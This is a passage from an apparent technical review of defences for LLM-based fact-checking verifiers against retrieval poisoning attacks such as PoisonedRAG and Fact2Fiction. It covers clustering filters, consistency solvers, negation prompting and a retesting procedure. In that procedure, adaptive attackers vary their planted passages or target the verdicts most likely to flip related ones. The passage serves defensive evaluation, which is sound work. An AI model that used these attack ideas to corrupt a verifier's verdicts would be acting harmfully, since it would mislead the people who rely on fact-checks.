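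Clustering helped most, but less against Fact2Fiction than against PoisonedRAG, because Fact2Fiction writes passages for different sub-questions and they resemble each other less. On DEFAME under Fact2Fiction, clustering cut reversals by 16.4 points but failures by only 8.6, so about half of the prevented reversals seem to have become undecided verdicts. This would hinder an attacker who wants a false claim endorsed, but one who only wants a true finding dismissed would often still succeed.

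These were news-type claims, and the filter may do more harm in science. Three trials of the same drug with the same result can produce very similar abstracts, and a filter that flags similar texts could remove the best-replicated evidence. The experiment measured damage from attacks, so a developer also needs to run the filter on a clean scientific collection and count how many correct verdicts are lost.

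### Changing verdicts with a solver

After a verifier has judged several related claims, a program called a solver can change some of the verdicts to make them consistent. *BeliefBank* (2021) did this with a language model's answers about everyday facts, such as whether a poodle is a dog. People supplied the rules connecting the facts. An earlier version of the work, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), explains that reversing an answer the model gave with a confidence of 0.9, for example, adds a penalty of 0.9. Breaking a rule also adds a penalty, and the solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

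This example uses the earlier trial, in which a drug lowered blood pressure in women and had no effect in men. A verifier judges three claims in two separate cases, and the confidence scores are invented. The evidence settles all three claims, so the example leaves out the "not enough information" label.

| Claim: the drug lowered blood pressure in | Correct verdict | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
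| women | supported | supported, 0.9 | supported, 0.9 |
| men | refuted | refuted, 0.8 | supported, 0.7 |
| women and men | refuted | supported, 0.6 | refuted, 0.6 |

Each case has one wrong verdict, and each breaks the rule for "and". If the solver may not break that rule, four combinations remain.

| Women, men, women and men | Penalty, first case | Penalty, second case |
|---|---|---|
| supported, supported, supported | 0.8 | **0.6** |
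| supported, refuted, refuted | **0.6** | 0.7 |
| refuted, supported, refuted | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| refuted, refuted, refuted | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In the first case, the solver reverses the verdict on the compound claim, and all three verdicts become correct. In the second, it reverses the same verdict, but that verdict was already right. This removes the visible contradiction and leaves the verifier with two wrong verdicts instead of one. If an attack produces a confident error on one claim, the error could spread to logically related claims in this way.

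The repair also depends on how the solver converts confidence into penalties. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced ConCoRD, which weighs answers by their odds. Suppose a verifier supports one claim with 0.95 confidence but refutes two claims entailed by that claim, with 0.6 confidence each. The solver must reverse either the first verdict or both of the others. BeliefBank adds the confidences of the reversed verdicts, giving penalties of 0.95 for the first option and 1.2 for the second, so it favours reversing the most confident verdict. Weighing by odds would keep that verdict, because its odds are 19 to 1, while the combined odds for the other two are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1.

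ConCoRD also replaced the hand-written rules with relations found by an entailment model. This made the method easier to apply to new topics, but an entailment model that confuses "increases" with "does not decrease" would give the solver a false rule to enforce. Checking many claims is also slow. Cheng and colleagues point out that the time needed to test chains of three statements grows with the cube of the number of statements, so 100 claims would produce about a million combinations.

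A newer alternative to changing the verdict with the lowest confidence is to reread the evidence. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials. When its solver finds a conflict, a separate component rereads the patient's record with the conflicting items in view and proposes the smallest correction that the record supports. If the record supports no correction, the result is left unchanged. In the second case above, rereading the trial's results for men could correct the verdict that the solver left wrong.

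### Asking about a claim and its negation

Huang and colleagues applied consistency while the model was still reaching its answer. Their method asks for a verdict on a statement and on its negation, then proceeds as follows:

1. If the two verdicts fit together and at least one is decisive, it accepts them.
2. If either is "unknown", it asks again and requires the model to name the missing fact before it may keep that answer.
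3. If one verdict is now decisive and the other still "unknown", the decisive one determines both.
4. If both remain "unknown", it asks whether the premises entail each statement, yes or no. It accepts a decisive verdict only if exactly one answer is yes.
5. If both verdicts are decisive but contradict each other, a further prompt chooses between them.

They tested this on 204 problems written in formal logic.

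| Model and method | Accuracy | Answered "unknown" | Accuracy of decisive verdicts | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single question | 63.7% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, with negation | 68.1% | 53.9% | 83.0% | 4.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single question | 42.2% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with negation | 49.0% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 4.91 |

Both gains in accuracy were larger than chance would explain, but Claude also gave 12 more decisive verdicts that were wrong, along with 22 more that were correct. It gave decisive verdicts on 21 of the 69 problems whose correct answer was "unknown", up from 13. A scientific verifier with the same tendency would give decisive verdicts on questions that the evidence leaves open.

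The comparison doesn't show whether the negation caused the improvement, because Huang and colleagues did not test repeating the original question four or five times. Their single-question baseline was also deliberately strict, since it allowed no written reasoning.

The method's final verdicts on a statement and its negation are always consistent, because it derives one from the other. A consistency score on such pairs would be perfect even if every verdict were wrong. The method also offers limited protection against reworded claims, because it forms the negation by putting "not" in front of the statement, and any wording that confuses the model then appears in both questions.

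### What a solver does not check

A verifier's conclusions can be consistent with each other without being supported by evidence. In *SymStep* (2026), a method for logic puzzles, a language model proposes one conclusion at a time, and a program rejects any that contradicts those already accepted. The program can still accept an invented conclusion if nothing accepted so far rules it out, and that conclusion may cause it to reject a correct one later.

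A solver's result also depends on how sentences are translated into logic. *SatIR* (2026), another system for matching patients to trials, checks a formula's meaning after its solver has approved it. Common translation errors include reversing a requirement, dropping a qualifier or attaching it to the wrong term. If "women with untreated cancer" becomes "women with cancer", the formula may be consistent and still admit the wrong patients. Kekatos and colleagues call the output of such a mistake a "confidently wrong certificate", which they consider worse than no certificate because it can pass scrutiny that a verdict alone would not.

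### Sound conclusions that mislead readers

In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) criticize fact-checkers that turn claims into logical formulas and accept any claim that follows from verified facts. They argue that a claim may leave readers with a false belief even when the translation is correct and the proof is valid.

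In their main example, the verified fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. The rule for "or" then implies that tariffs will rise for France or for some other European countries. But people who hear "A or B" tend to conclude that both are possible, and nothing in the verified fact suggests a rise for other countries. Conditionals cause a similar problem. "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up" is true in formal logic whenever tariffs will rise anyway, but readers take it to mean that lower rates would prevent the rise.

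The blood-pressure trial has the same problem. It supports the claim that the drug worked "in women, in men or in both", and the consistency rules require that verdict. But a reader could reasonably conclude from it that the drug might help men, which the trial refutes.

Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a claim. The verifier would check each conclusion and score the original claim by the share that the evidence supports. They advise against training models for this task to follow formal logic strictly, because that could suppress their ability to predict what readers will infer.

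They support the argument with research on human reasoning but do not test the proposal. Averaging could also hide the misleading conclusion, since a claim with nine harmless implications and one dangerous one would score 90%. A verifier could avoid this by reporting the unsupported implication itself. The advice on training conflicts with fine-tuning for consistency only if the same model both judges entailment and predicts readers' conclusions. A developer could train one model for the first task and use another for the second.

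Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on formal methods, since part of a fact-checker's work is spotting statements that are true but misleading. They defend formal methods on the grounds that other people can check a proof. Most automated fact-checkers give no independently checkable record of which document settled the question or what would have changed the verdict, so confident mistakes look the same as correct answers.

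They also argue that the objection is weaker for arithmetic. They cite VeriFin, which uses a solver to check financial claims against company filings. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. A system that rejected every claim would also accept no false ones, so the result is hard to interpret without the share of true claims that VeriFin accepted. Still, it is measured evidence, which the proposal by Chan and colleagues lacks. A solver seems worth the effort for scientific claims about doses, percentages or trial criteria. Its approval should not be enough to accept a claim whose effect depends on emphasis or on what it leaves out.

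The objection also gives no reason to tolerate contradictory verdicts on the same evidence, which remain errors however readers interpret the sentences.

### Retesting the repaired verifier

A repair can look successful because it was tested on the same attacks it was built to stop, or because the verifier now declines to answer more often. The following procedure checks for both problems.

1. **Set aside new source claims.** Choose claims that played no part in designing, training or tuning the repair. Keep all versions of a claim together, along with other claims that rely on the same abstract. Otherwise a trained verifier may recognize the evidence.
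2. **Run the old and repaired verifiers side by side.** Use the same collection, model version and query limit, and repeat some requests to measure chance variation. If the repair uses five model calls, also compare it with the old verifier's most common answer over five tries.
3. **Write fresh alterations.** Start with the saved attacks to confirm that the known failures are gone. Then run a new search against the repaired verifier, because attacks found on the old one may miss its remaining weaknesses. Include at least one type of alteration that the repair was not designed for.
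4. **Test an attacker who knows the defence.** Tell the person designing the attack how the repair works and let them adapt to it. For attack-reflection, the search can favour rewrites that raise no warning. For clustering, the planted passages in a private test collection can vary more in wording and content. For a solver, the attack can aim at the verdict most likely to change the others.
5. **Measure clean accuracy.** Compare the two verifiers claim by claim on unaltered claims, separately for each correct verdict. An overall drop of three points could hide a much larger one among supported claims.
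6. **Include changes that should reverse the verdict.** These catch a repair that works by ignoring every alteration.
7. **Record the rate of abstention.** Count how often each verifier answers "not enough information", both when the evidence settles the claim and when it does not. Suppose that under attack the old verifier gets 50 of 100 decidable claims right, gives the opposite verdict on 40 and abstains on 10. If the repaired one gets 50 right, reverses 10 and abstains on 40, accuracy under attack is still 50%. The repair has prevented many false endorsements but recovered no correct verdicts.
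8. **Recheck any confidence threshold.** Some verifiers abstain below a threshold chosen to keep errors under a stated limit. Kekatos and colleagues note that such guarantees assume new claims resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker selects claims that do not, so measure the error rate again on the attacked claims.
9. **Decide by use.** Before seeing the results, state how much clean accuracy, abstention and running cost the repair may add or lose. A service that publishes verdicts automatically may accept more abstentions to avoid false endorsements. A tool that helps researchers find evidence may not, because a missed finding could cost them more than a doubtful verdict they can check.
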